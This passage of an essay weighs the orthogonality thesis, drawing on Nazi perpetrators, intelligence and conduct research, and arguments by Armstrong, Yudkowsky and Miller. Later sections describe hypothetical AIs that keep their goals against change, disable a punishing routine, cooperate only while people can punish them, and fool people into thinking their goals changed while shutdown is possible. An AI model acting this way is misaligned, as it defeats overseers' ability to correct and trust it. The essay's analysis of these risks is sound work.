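The Nazi government dismissed Jewish academics and threatened their lives, which is a simpler explanation for many of those departures. A Jewish physicist had a strong reason to leave whether or not he had any special moral insight. Aaronson is right that the Allies gained brilliant people because of how the two sides behaved. This shows that persecution harms a country that depends on science, but it is weak evidence that intelligence improves a person's goals.

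Readers of Aaronson's essay also object to treating the war as a test. One notes that the Soviet army did by far the largest part of the fighting against Germany, on behalf of a dictator who repeatedly purged intellectuals. Another says that the smaller side usually loses a war, and that the First World War ended similarly without any Nazis. Both objections seem right. A single war with many causes could not measure a correlation between intelligence and goals, and the winner's morality doesn't affect whether an agent can be both brilliant and harmful.

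Aaronson uses a more general argument about education to reject the practical version of the thesis. If it were true, he says, education would make people better at getting what they already want without improving what they want. But he thinks education has improved people's goals, and credits it with widening empathy and helping to end slavery and emancipate women. He allows for exceptions, such as A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist, who he thinks should never have learned how to build nuclear weapons.

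One gap in this argument is that education differs from intelligence. A school that teaches children that slavery is wrong may improve their goals without making them any better at planning. A reader named Joshua Zelinsky identifies another gap, which is that education might improve people because of how the typical human brain works. If so, the same lessons might do nothing for a very different kind of mind.

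Aaronson accepts the weak form in the discussion below the essay. He tells Yudkowsky that he never denied that superintelligent paperclip maximisers exist among all possible designs, and that he is "fully on board" with the thesis if it claims nothing more. He disagrees about which minds people are likely to build. He expects them to resemble GPT, learning about the world and about what they ought to do "as part of the same package". That is a reason to doubt that AI is dangerous by default, but it needs evidence about how developers train AI.

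In another reply, Aaronson weakens his case for a correlation by saying that, in his experience, kindliness "has no correlation whatsoever with either education or intelligence". He thinks both do correlate with the ability to make morally justified decisions in unfamiliar situations, though neither is necessary or sufficient for it. Benevolence is closer to kindliness than to good judgement in hard cases, so Aaronson seems to accept that the quality that matters most here does not correlate with intelligence, at least among people. His experience is only an anecdote, and statistics on intelligence and conduct are a better guide.

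### What did the perpetrators want?

The harder question for the atrocity argument is whether the perpetrators had harmful final goals. A man who organises a massacre may want the victims dead as an end in itself. Or he may want something ordinary, such as a promotion, or believe falsehoods that make the massacre seem necessary.

In their book *Making a Career in Dictatorship*, the political scientists Christian Gläßel and Adam Scharpf emphasise promotion as a motive. According to DW's *Hitler's henchmen killed for promotions and recognition* (2026), they analysed the careers of thousands of Argentine army officers, using records of graduation ranks, promotions and retirements since 1870. The army had long promoted officers on merit and pushed out those who fell behind. The worse an officer performed, the more likely he was to join the secret police, where he could rescue his career by torturing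 and killing for the military dictatorship. After a few years there, he could expect a better-paid post elsewhere in the army.

No comparable dataset exists for Nazi Germany, so Gläßel and Scharpf rely on individual biographies. They argue that many Einsatzgruppen leaders were new to police work and felt a strong need to prove themselves, and that the SS leadership exploited this. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, recommended thinning out the ranks from time to time so that the remaining men would work harder, knowing that promotion was not guaranteed.

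The men at Wannsee fit this explanation in part. Jasch and Kreutzmüller count five of them among the many Germans who joined the Nazi Party for opportunistic reasons once it was securely in power. They also say that Reinhard Heydrich, who led the meeting, joined the SS after failing to start a career elsewhere and became radical only after joining. His membership seems to have started as a way to get a job and later become a matter of conviction.

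The Argentine results lend some support to Aaronson's claim about mediocrity. The officers who did the dictatorship's worst work tended to be the weaker performers in their profession, so they are poor examples of exceptional intelligence. But an officer's record depends on more than intelligence, and a tendency among Argentine officers does not show that Rasch, who had two doctorates, was mediocre.

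If a perpetrator wanted only promotion, killing was an instrumental goal. In a decent country he might have earned his promotion by building roads. His case would then be poor evidence that high intelligence can go with cruelty as a final goal, but good evidence that intelligence does not stop someone from killing people when it helps him get what he wants. A benevolent person would have refused the promotion, so his case still shows that intelligence does not guarantee benevolence. He also resembles the paperclip maximiser more closely than a sadist does, because he kills for a goal that has nothing to do with his victims.

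But career pressure is probably not the whole explanation. Taylor examined the trial records of 22 Einsatzgruppen officers and concluded that Nazi ideology, particularly antisemitism, was their main motive. Earl (2002), in a dissertation on the same trial, found that the defendants were alike in age and education but did not all kill for ideological reasons. The two conclusions are compatible, since a motive can be the main one in a group without motivating every member.

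Waldemar Klingelhöfer, the former opera singer, shows how hard it can be to separate these motives. Gläßel and Scharpf use him as an example of career pressure. But DW reports that he joined an antisemitic association in 1920, long before the SS could offer him a career, and later published a book about the supposed influence of Jews and Freemasons in Russia.

The judges in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 9* recount that he said at his trial he would have been happy if Hitler had won the war, even with Germany in ruins, two million Germans dead and all of Europe devastated. Neither ambition nor concern for his country explains that answer very well. It sounds as if he had come to want Hitler's victory for its own sake, though a single answer in court is weak evidence of anyone's final goals.

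Testimony of this kind is generally unreliable because defendants have reasons to misrepresent their motives. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt watched the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the transport of Jews to the death camps, and concluded that ideology had played little part in what he did. Taylor says most scholars now think she was too willing to believe him. He also notes that West German law required prosecutors to prove that the men of Battalion 101 had wanted to kill Jews, which gave those men a good reason to deny being antisemites.

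### The Socratic reply

Plato's Socrates held that nobody knowingly does wrong. He thought everyone pursues what seems good to them, so a person who does evil must be mistaken about what is good. If he is right, the perpetrators acted out of ignorance, and someone hopeful about AI can argue that a more intelligent agent would not have made their mistake.

Some of the Nuremberg testimony fits this view. When the defendant Erich Naumann was asked whether there was anything morally wrong with Hitler's order to kill the Jews, he said he considered it "right because it was necessary". According to the Nuremberg Trials Project, he also confirmed that he saw nothing wrong with it even though it involved killing defenceless people. If he was telling the truth, he did not knowingly do wrong.

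Perpetrators like Naumann could have been mistaken about facts, morality or both. Nazi propaganda falsely blamed the Jews for starting the war, and a better reasoner would be more likely to recognise this factual error. The belief that it is acceptable to kill defenceless people for the good of one's country is a moral belief, and whether more intelligence would correct it too depends partly on whether there are moral truths to discover.

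The judges thought some defendants had "made themselves believe" that they were serving Germany, and blamed this on ambition and blind loyalty. The historian Raul Hilberg, whose work Taylor summarises, describes similar rationalisations. Perpetrators told themselves that the Jews deserved punishment, that their superiors were responsible, and that they themselves could not have changed anything. If people adopt beliefs because those beliefs let them do what they already want, greater intelligence might only make them better at finding excuses.

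Ernst Biberstein, the former clergyman among the defendants, had left the church and claimed to have founded a religion based on love of his fellow men. He admitted attending executions and said he had offered the victims no religious comfort because he assumed they were atheists. He insisted that he had not sinned against the commandment of love. He knew the moral teaching well, but it did not lead him to help the victims.

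Even if the Socratic view is right and every perpetrator was sincerely mistaken about what is good, human intelligence does not guarantee benevolence. Some perpetrators were highly intelligent, but their intelligence did not ensure that they knew what is good, so it did not make them benevolent. Anyone who still holds that intelligence guarantees benevolence has to say that the guarantee begins at a level no human has reached.

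The Socratic view itself is also doubtful, because people often seem to do things they believe are wrong, such as lying to a friend to avoid embarrassment, and feel guilty as they do it. Dung argues that a superintelligence could likewise know which final goal is morally right and still keep a different one, for the same reason that a paperclip maximiser would go on wanting paperclips.

### From people to machines

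Yudkowsky objected that the evidence in Aaronson's essay is "all within humans", who share many emotions and desires and tend to reflect on themselves in similar ways. He was criticising an optimistic argument, but the objection applies equally to the atrocity argument, because Nazi officials were also human.

Much human cruelty depends on drives that evolution gave us, such as loyalty to our own group and the desire for status. An AI might have none of these drives, and so lack some of the motives that led people to take part in the Holocaust. But human kindness also depends on evolved drives, such as sympathy for people who suffer, and an AI might lack those too. We therefore can't infer from these cases whether an AI would be better or worse than a person of similar ability.

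All the cases also come from a narrow range of intelligence. The difference between an average official and a brilliant physicist may be tiny compared with the difference between the physicist and a superintelligence. Someone could therefore argue that benevolence appears only far above the human level, and examples of educated murderers would not refute this. Similarly, water at sea level doesn't boil at 90 degrees Celsius, but it does boil if heated further.

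But he would need a positive reason to expect such a change, and human history can't provide one. If the doctorates held by participants in the Wannsee Conference aren't evidence about a superintelligence, then neither is the moral progress that Aaronson credits to education. Likewise, the existence of brilliant and kind people refutes the strong form only within the human range. Either side needs an argument about how minds work to settle what is possible far above that range.

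The cases are even less useful for estimating likelihood. Suppose historians could establish exactly what share of highly intelligent people would take part in an atrocity if their government asked them to. That share would depend on human drives, upbringing, and the pressures those people faced. Training shapes AI systems quite differently, so there would be no reason to expect the same share among them.

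Aaronson also acknowledges the limits of his evidence. He puts the chance that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction at about 2%. One reader asked how comparisons with humans could make him confident that advanced AI would have human-like values. Aaronson answered that he was far from confident, and that his "uncertain analogies" were enough only to lower his estimate of the danger. The reader replied that he did not see how such evidence could justify anything close to 98% confidence that AI will not destroy civilisation.

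## Among people, does higher intelligence go with better conduct?

More intelligent people have fewer convictions for violence, and they cooperate more in experiments where cooperating benefits them. The evidence that they are kinder is much weaker. This difference matters because the orthogonality thesis is about final goals, and people can behave well because they are prudent or untempted as well as because they care about others.

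### Violent crime in Sweden

The best data on crime come from Sweden, where almost every young man took an intelligence test at about 18 because military service was compulsory. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, matched the test scores of 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975 with court records up to 2009. They counted convictions for offences such as assault, robbery and homicide, but not sexual offences.

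The test gave scores from 1 to 9, with an average of 5. Among the brothers the researchers studied most closely, men with no violent conviction averaged 5.2 and men with at least one averaged 3.8. Frisell and colleagues describe this gap as more than a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. But the standard deviation on this test was 2, so the 1.4-point gap is about 0.7 standard deviations.

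The figures for full brothers imply that roughly 11% of men who scored 3 had a violent conviction, compared with 6% of men who scored 5 and 1% of men with the top score of 9. The simple correlation between test score and having a violent conviction is about −0.18.

Family background could produce such a trend by itself if, for example, neglectful parents tended to raise children who both scored lower and became violent. Adjusting for family income, single motherhood and the size of the home town made almost no difference. The researchers then compared brothers in 119,195 pairs of full brothers. The link shrank by about half, but the lower-scoring brother was still more likely to have a conviction, so what brothers share does not explain the whole link. The link shrank less among half-brothers who grew up together, and least among half-brothers who grew up apart.

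Some of this shrinkage comes from errors in the test, which matter more when two people's true scores are close. But Frisell and colleagues calculated that the test would have to be implausibly unreliable for these errors to explain all of it. So part of the link seems to come from something brothers share, perhaps the way their parents raised them.

The rest of the link may not come from intelligence changing what people want. Brothers also differ in how impulsive they are, and comparing them can't separate the effects of impulsiveness from those of intelligence. The researchers think it likely that less intelligent offenders are easier to identify and do worse under questioning, which would inflate the link. More intelligent men also tend to have better legal ways of making money. All of these would lower the conviction rate of intelligent men even if intelligence didn't make them kinder.

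Court records also miss some of the worst conduct. An official who organises a massacre on his government's orders is unlikely to appear in his country's register of violent offenders.

### Psychopathy

Personality tests come closer to measuring what people care about. Psychopathy is a cluster of traits that includes callousness, lack of remorse, manipulativeness and impulsiveness. In an influential early description from 1941, the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described psychopaths as having good intelligence, and the brilliant psychopath has since become a familiar character in films.

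Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems*, combined 94 studies of 46,784 people and found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy. More intelligent people were slightly less psychopathic, but intelligence accounted for only about 0.5% of the variation in psychopathy. The correlations between intelligence and the separate parts of psychopathy were more mixed.

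| Trait | Correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|
| Psychopathy overall | −0.07 |
| Interpersonal traits, such as charm and grandiosity | 0.14 |
| Emotional traits, such as callousness and lack of remorse | −0.16 |
| Impulsive lifestyle | −0.05 (could be chance) |
| Antisocial behaviour | −0.12 (could be chance) |
| Boldness, which only some tests include | 0.15 |

The correlation with callousness is the most relevant here, because callousness is close to the opposite of benevolence. It is some evidence that more intelligent people have slightly better goals, and not only more self-control, but the evidence is weak because the underlying studies disagreed more than chance would explain. When the researchers combined the emotional and interpersonal traits into one score, as many psychologists do, the correlation with intelligence was almost exactly zero. They think the overall link between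 psychopathy and intelligence comes mainly from the impulsive and antisocial traits.

Michels (2021), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, combined 143 studies and found nearly the same correlation between intelligence and psychopathy, about −0.08. The two results are only partly independent, because Michels used some studies the other team had already collected. The correlations with narcissism and with Machiavellianism, a cold and manipulative attitude toward others, were both about 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

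When Michels pooled the individual scores of 966 people from seven studies, the correlation between psychopathy and intelligence was −0.32, much stronger than the −0.08 in the main analysis. Michels could not tell whether this was a coincidence or a sign that the main analysis understates the link, but trusted the main analysis's much larger set of studies more. That seems reasonable, though the true correlation could be somewhat stronger than −0.08.

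Michels also cites earlier research which found that intelligence is unrelated to honesty-humility, a personality trait that people who exploit others tend to lack. Aaronson's impression that kindliness does not correlate with intelligence therefore looks roughly right, and any correlation is probably small.

### Cooperation in repeated games

Economists have studied good conduct more directly, by testing whether people cooperate when they could gain by cheating. Their standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gets more by defecting, whatever the other does.

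Repeating the game can change which choice earns more. Suppose two players get $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose also that once anyone defects, both players defect from then on. Defecting then gains a player $2 now and loses her $2 in every later round. If there is a 75% chance of another round after each one, she can expect three more rounds, so she loses $6 later to gain $2 now. If the chance is 25%, she can expect a third of a round, so she loses about 67 cents later for the same gain.

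The economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos ran such games for real money. They first reported the results in *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). According to the blog post *cooperative smarts* (2015), 130 people took part in this version. The researchers grouped them by their scores on Raven's matrices, a reasoning test that does not depend on general knowledge, and people played within their own group.

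The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated about equally often at first. Over time, the higher-scoring groups rose to almost full cooperation, while cooperation in the lower-scoring groups declined. But when Proto and colleagues made further rounds less likely, this difference disappeared.

The more intelligent players did not cooperate more from the start, nor did they cooperate more when cooperation paid less. If they had simply been kinder, we would expect them to have done both. They seem to have been better at recognising that cheating would leave them worse off later, and at acting on it. That is skill at pursuing their own goals, which is what "intelligence" means in the orthogonality thesis. A paperclip maximiser would also cooperate with anyone whose help was worth more to it than the gains from cheating.

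The extended study, *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019), also grouped people by personality. Agreeableness, the trait closest to kindness, raised cooperation only temporarily, while the effect of intelligence was large and lasting. Kindness may help people start cooperating, but in these games foresight did more to keep them cooperating.

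Later experiments give a less favorable picture of intelligent players. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, told players how intelligent their partners were. This reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players put less trust in partners of lower intelligence. In another game, both players wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes. When the two outcomes were not very unequal, the more intelligent players tried to force the one they preferred.

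This kind of cooperation gives little reassurance about superintelligence, because it depends on the other player being able to reward cooperation and punish cheating. A machine that cooperated only because people could reward or punish it would have no reason to continue once they no longer could.

### Do ethicists behave better?

Intelligence may improve people's conduct only when they use it to think carefully about right and wrong, as professors of ethics do for a living. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared ethics professors with other philosophers and with professors in other fields. They asked several hundred American professors about topics including voting, eating meat, giving to charity, donating blood, keeping in touch with their mothers and answering students' emails. They could also check what the professors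 actually did in some of these areas.

The ethicists held somewhat stricter views on a few questions, including eating meat and giving to charity, but they did not clearly behave better than both other groups on any issue.

This counts against the idea that moral reflection reliably improves conduct, at least among people who are already highly educated. The study doesn't test the effect of intelligence, since all three groups were professors. It also measured fairly ordinary behaviour, so it doesn't show whether ethicists would be less likely to take part in an atrocity. And some people may choose to study ethics because they find it hard to live well, in which case reflection could have improved their conduct without making it better than their colleagues'. Still, the gap between the ethicists' beliefs and their behaviour is a problem for the view that a machine will become good by working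 out what is right.

### A trend is not a guarantee

Suppose that intelligence and good conduct have a correlation of 0.2, which is higher than most of the personality data would justify, and that both are normally distributed. If "bad conduct" means conduct more than one standard deviation below average, about 16% of people fall into that category.

Someone three standard deviations above average in intelligence, a level only about one person in 740 exceeds, has an expected conduct 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 standard deviations above average. But conduct varies almost as much among people of her intelligence as in the whole population, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.2²), or about 0.98. For her conduct to be bad, it would have to be 1.6 population standard deviations below the expected level, which is about 1.63 standard deviations for people of her intelligence. The chance of that is about 5%.

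The table gives the same chance for other correlations and levels of intelligence.

| Correlation | Average intelligence | 1 SD above | 2 SD above | 3 SD above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 0.07 | 16% | 14% | 13% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 11% | 8% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 4% | 1% | 0.2% |

With a correlation of 0.2, the risk of bad conduct would be about two thirds lower for the most intelligent people, a worthwhile reduction. But in a country of 300 million, about 400,000 people would be more than three standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, and nearly 20,000 of them would still behave badly. The weak form would therefore be true among people.

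The example also shows why listing intelligent people who behaved badly is a poor argument against a trend, since we should expect thousands of them whether the correlation is 0.2 or zero.

### Extending the trend to machines

If the trend continued, sufficiently high intelligence would make good conduct practically certain. With a correlation of 0.2, an agent about 18 standard deviations above the human average in intelligence (an IQ of roughly 370) would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of bad conduct. Some people expect machines to become far more intelligent than any IQ score could describe.

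In an online debate about the thesis, a critic compares this inference to one about rockets. Very large rockets such as the Saturn V blow up less often than the smaller ones that start-ups build, and the small rockets used in war are meant to explode. But it would be foolish to conclude that a hastily built rocket a hundred times bigger than the Saturn V wouldn't blow up.

Someone replies that bigger rockets are safer because their explosions cost more, which leads builders to spend more on testing. But nobody tests clever brains more thoroughly than others, so testing can't explain the pattern in people. If intelligence and goals are unrelated in machines, he says, there should be some explanation of why they seem to be related in people.

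Studies of people suggest some reasons why more intelligent people might behave better. They may have had better upbringings and be less impulsive. They also have more to lose from prison and are better at seeing when cooperation benefits them. None of these explanations requires intelligence itself to produce kinder goals, and several depend on circumstances that a powerful machine might not share.

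The small negative correlation between intelligence and callousness is harder to explain this way. It might mean that understanding other people makes us care about them a little more. But that effect could depend on sympathy, which a machine might lack.

The rocket comparison shows that we have to know what causes a trend before we can extend it far beyond the cases we have seen, not that the trend fails for machines. If bigger rockets are safer because of testing, the size of a huge untested rocket is no reason to think it is safe. If we found a correlation between intelligence and good conduct in AI systems, we would also need to know its cause, since developers might be putting more safety work into their most capable models.

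### Do people expect intelligent machines to be moral?

Many people do seem to make this inference. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine preregistered studies with about 3,900 participants in total. (Researchers preregister a study by publishing their plan beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.)

In one study, British participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. They learned that experts had rated the agent's intelligence as extremely high or very low, and then judged how moral, trustworthy and dangerous the agent would be. Participants rated the intelligent agents as more moral, whether human or machine. The difference in intelligence accounted for about 11% of the variation in these ratings.

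A more intelligent machine might be more moral in the sense that it knows better which acts people consider wrong, which the researchers call moral competence, or in the sense that it cares more about avoiding harm, which they call moral motivation. Only moral motivation would make its goals better. In two further studies, participants were therefore asked about the two separately and told to think of intelligence purely as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent has, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

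Participants still expected both moral competence and moral motivation to rise with intelligence. In the study where they compared the same agent before and after a breakthrough that made it far more intelligent, ratings of moral competence rose by about 2.4 points on a seven-point scale. Ratings of moral motivation rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.8 for OmegaAI. So participants expected greater intelligence to improve OmegaAI's motives more than Tom's, although we have far less reason to expect that improvement in a machine. This difference did not appear in the last study, when people were asked directly how much each quality would change.

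In that last study, participants expected greater intelligence to make OmegaAI both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Earlier studies gave mixed results on danger, and in one of them extra intelligence made the AI seem very slightly less dangerous. People may think, sensibly enough, that a more capable machine would probably mean well but could do more damage if it did not.

The experiments are limited because participants had little to base their answers on except OmegaAI's intelligence. Some may also have assumed that a company able to build such a machine would take care to make it safe. Myers and Everett think that more capable AI systems do currently tend to match human moral judgements better, largely because of deliberate safety work. They worry that people who credit intelligence instead will keep trusting capable systems even if developers stop doing that work.

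The participants also may not have rejected the orthogonality thesis. Myers and Everett describe them as resisting it, and at one point write that, if the thesis is true, we should be able to infer nothing about an AI's goals from its intelligence. That is the no-correlation claim, but elsewhere in the paper they correctly say that the thesis is compatible with a correlation. The participants' answers contradict only the no-correlation claim. To find out whether people reject the weak form, researchers would have to ask them whether a brilliant machine with terrible goals is possible.

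## Can a mind of any intelligence be built with any goal?

A mind of any intelligence could probably exist with any goal. We can argue for this from how planning works, without relying on human cases. The same arguments give weaker support to the no-extra-difficulty claim, that an agent with a strange goal need not be more complicated or less capable than any other. They also apply rather poorly to neural networks, the kind of AI that companies now build.

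### Planning works the same way for any goal

Suppose a machine runs a steel mill for a year. It can make paperclips or hospital beds, and it can start at once or upgrade the mill first. It estimates that the upgrade has a 60% chance of working.

| Plan | If the upgrade works (60%) | If it fails (40%) | Expected paperclips | Expected beds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips at once | no upgrade | no upgrade | 10 million | 0 |
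| Make beds at once | no upgrade | no upgrade | 0 | 1,000 |
| Upgrade, then make paperclips | 30 million paperclips | 5 million paperclips | 20 million | 0 |
| Upgrade, then make beds | 3,000 beds | 500 beds | 0 | 2,000 |

The expected numbers are averages weighted by probability. For example, 0.6 × 30 million + 0.4 × 5 million = 20 million.

A utility function, U, describes what the machine wants by giving every outcome a number. For each plan, the machine multiplies the probability of each outcome by its U and adds up the results:

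expected value of a plan = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the plan) × U(outcome)

It then carries out the plan with the highest total. Whether U counts paperclips or beds, the machine considers the same plans, does the same arithmetic, and upgrades the mill first, because the upgrade helps with either goal. After that, it makes whichever item U counts.

U appears in only one place in this calculation. The chance that the upgrade works is a fact about the mill, and having beds as its goal does not help a machine estimate it. Changing U therefore changes what the machine does without making it a worse planner. Armstrong calls the orthogonality thesis "trivially true" for such machines, since we could give them any utility function.

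A real machine could not list every plan, because there are far too many. It would need shortcuts for finding good ones, and those shortcuts might work better for some goals than for others. Theorists often avoid this problem by imagining agents with unlimited computing power. The best known is AIXI, a mathematical agent that no computer could run. It weighs up every computable environment it might be in and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

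AIXI is also less flexible than it looks. In a draft of his paper, Armstrong wrote that it would work with any utility function. A commenter pointed out that AIXI can maximise only a signal it receives as input, because it has no fixed model of the world in which to identify paperclips. In the published version, Armstrong instead pairs each measurable goal with a reward signal. But such an agent's goal is to maximise the signal, so if it could set the signal to its maximum directly, it would have no further reason to make paperclips. Miller and colleagues say that in such a case we were mistaken about the machine's final goal.

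The formal argument therefore works best for a machine that can already recognise paperclips in its own model of the world. This limits AIXI but doesn't refute the thesis. Yudkowsky explains on Arbital that the thesis requires only that some possible design exist for each goal, even if many designs will not accept every goal.

### The aliens and the pill

Yudkowsky's story about aliens who pay for paperclips extends the idea to minds with limited computing power. If people could do a good job of making paperclips for money, a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake should also be able to.

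Someone might object that the machine would lack curiosity, so it would study only paperclips, never discover electromagnetism, and fall behind more inquisitive rivals. Yudkowsky replies on Arbital that if we can see that studying electromagnetism would eventually lead to more paperclips, a machine at least as clever can see it too, and would study electromagnetism for that reason.

This argument is meant to support the no-extra-difficulty claim as well as bare possibility, but it shows only that an odd goal can be easy to achieve, not that it is easy to hold as a final goal. Anton Geraschenko, the sceptic in Arbital's *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, makes this objection in the same discussion. The people in the story only want the money, so they never have to want paperclips for their own sake.

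Yudkowsky next argues that an agent would keep its goal. If Gandhi were offered a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he doesn't want people to die and knows he would kill some if he took it. A paperclip maximiser would refuse a pill that made it care about living beings, for the same reason. In the steel mill, the machine that counts paperclips expects 20 million if it keeps its goal and none if it comes to want beds, so changing its goal is a bad plan by its present standard.

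However, the argument shows only that the agent has a motive to keep its goal. Geraschenko points out that an agent might be unable to become arbitrarily powerful while keeping its goal. His example is circular preferences, which would lead an agent to pay for one swap after another until it had what it started with and less money. The agent might want to keep these preferences, but it would be easy to exploit for as long as it kept them.

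Some theorists have tried to close this gap by describing agents that can rewrite themselves and still keep their goals. According to Arbital, the most advanced designs in early 2017 needed computing time that was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. One such function, 2^(2^n), reaches a 309-digit value when n is 10, so these designs are far from practical. But a designer can give them any goal. Yudkowsky infers that anyone who expects every AI to end up valuing all sapient life must believe that people could make such designs efficient for that goal but not for making paperclips.

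Christiano thinks the only robust argument for the thesis is that agents with unlimited computing power could probably have any goal, and he notes that this argument doesn't address efficiency. He seems right about the evidence so far. The pill example makes it plausible that goals can last, but the no-extra-difficulty claim also requires that keeping an odd goal barely reduces an agent's efficiency, and nobody has shown this for agents of realistic size.

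### How much does the size of mind-space prove?

Yudkowsky also argues from the enormous number of possible minds. All human brains have the same basic parts, so human minds make up only a tiny fraction of the possible minds. He argues that the rest include minds with almost any goal.

Yudkowsky admits that arguing from the size of mind-space would work for almost any property of a mind, so he tests his arguments on the claim that some minds believe 2 + 2 = 5. The size of mind-space supports that claim as well as it supports the possibility of paperclip maximisers. But we would expect a mind with that belief to be weak or defective, and the argument doesn't rule out that a paperclip maximiser might be too. He concludes on Arbital that, for someone who doubts the thesis, the argument supports at best an "Ultraweak" version of it.

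His other arguments do better on this test. A machine that believes 2 + 2 = 5 will miscount its supplies, but wanting paperclips doesn't make it wrong about anything. Beliefs and goals also respond differently to evidence. Someone who thinks the sky is probably green has a reason to look up, and to change her mind if she sees blue. A paperclip maximiser would not ordinarily find evidence that it would make more paperclips by wanting something else.

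The word "AI" covers a vast range of possible designs, but people tend to ask what "AI" will want, as if it were a foreign tribe with its own customs. Yudkowsky keeps the argument because it corrects this habit. But it cannot show how common any goal would be among the AIs that people build.

### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong's paper, published in 2013, begins with agents that could exist in theory and ends with superintelligent ones that people could build.

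He first asks us to imagine a being with AIXI's impossible resources and some goal G. It must design an agent that could run in our universe and would achieve G as well as possible. If it succeeded, an agent with goal G would be possible in the real world, even though its designer could never exist. Anyone who denies that such an agent is possible must say that this being would fail. They must also say that a human society would fail even with a million years, huge resources and strong motivation, and that no training or evolution could ever produce the agent.

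Armstrong notes that these incredible-sounding consequences all follow from the denial itself, so they illustrate how strong it is but are not independent evidence against it. The thought experiment also has a loophole, because the best device for achieving G might have a different goal, just as a farmer who wants eggs keeps hens that don't share his goal.

The second step concerns AI of roughly human ability. Armstrong no longer assumes that an AI has a utility function that someone can swap, since neural networks, evolved programs and people don't work that way. He argues that we could give an AI any goal that some human has had, and then looks for ways to extend this to other goals. One starts from the observation that a man with a gun to his head will work hard at almost any task without becoming any less intelligent.

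Armstrong proposes putting the victim and the gunman into one machine. The victim is a human-level AI that cares most about its own survival. The gunman can be a simple routine that measures progress towards G and punishes or erases the AI if it falls short. The machine as a whole then pursues G. This partly fills the gap in the story of the aliens, because something the AI wants only as a means becomes the goal of a larger system. The design would be fragile, though, since the AI would have a strong reason to disable the routine.

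Armstrong concludes that methods like this would almost certainly allow people to build a human-level AI with any goal that a human can understand.

The last step is about superintelligence, where he thinks the thesis is most vulnerable. The process that produces a superintelligence might be unable to give it some goals. He distinguishes "incompleteness", meaning that large categories of goals are impossible to give it, from "convergence", meaning that every superintelligence people design ends up with one of a few goals. Incompleteness would be enough to refute the thesis, but critics usually argue for convergence.

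Armstrong argues against convergence by considering a designer with an immoral goal who suspects that intelligent machines drift towards morality. The designer would try everything possible to stop the drift, and if convergence is true, every such attempt must fail. Armstrong admits that this argument is weaker against incompleteness.

He also imagines an oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. A human-level AI with goal G could ask the oracle what each action would lead to, then choose the one that best serves G. In the steel mill, the oracle would fill in the table and the AI would apply U. Together they would be a superintelligence with goal G. If some goals are impossible for a superintelligence, he argues, then nobody could build an oracle, which seems hard to believe.

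A commenter on Armstrong's draft describes one way the orthogonality thesis could fail. An AI might need philosophical ability to improve itself beyond a certain level, and that ability might lead every agent to conclude that one particular goal is right. Armstrong answers that we don't know enough to call this likely, and asks why philosophical ability would have that effect. But the commenter claims only that it is more probable than "very unlikely", and the paper doesn't rule that out.

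Armstrong says his results do not "prove" the thesis for agents we could build, though they make it more likely. The results give good support to the claim that a mind of any intelligence could have any goal, but hardly any to the claim that building one involves no extra difficulty. A machine with a gunman inside, or one that has to consult an oracle before every action, could easily be clumsier than a machine with G as its own goal.

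### When other agents make a goal expensive

The Gandhi example assumes that changing his goal would bring him nothing he wants. Miller and colleagues describe situations in which a paperclip maximiser would make more paperclips if it stopped being a pure paperclip maximiser.

In one of them, a machine promises to reward a woman called Alice if she treats it well. Suppose it can make 100 paperclips with her help and 50 without, and giving the reward would reduce its total by 20. Once Alice has helped, the machine would make the most paperclips by breaking its promise. She foresees this and refuses, so it makes only 50. If it visibly rewrites itself so that it hates breaking promises, she helps, and it ends up with 80 after rewarding her.

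A machine might also change itself to hate giving in to blackmail, so that blackmailers would leave it alone. If it and another agent had to agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, it might make itself hate getting less than $80, although two machines that did this would both get nothing. These changes help only if other agents matter to the machine and can see at least part of what it wants. More intelligent machines would understand such games better, so Miller and colleagues conclude that a machine's goals would come to depend on its intelligence.

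In the harshest environment considered, many machines with the same technology compete for resources, and any that falls slightly behind dies. Each gives up a little more of its original goal to gain influence over the others, until almost none of it is left. The survivors might all want nearly the same thing. They could keep more of their original goals if they agreed to limit the competition, but each would fear that the others were cheating.

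Minds with strange goals are still possible under this objection. The machines start with such goals and change them only because doing so serves the goals they already have, which is the same reasoning that led Gandhi to refuse the pill. The objection shows that a possible goal may not last among powerful rivals.

It gives people only limited comfort. While we could still switch a machine off, it would have a reason to start genuinely caring about us, as happens in the short story that opens the paper. But the machine would do even better by fooling us into thinking it had changed. Later, among other superintelligences, it would benefit from caring about whoever has power, and that might not include us.

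### Neither independent nor locked together

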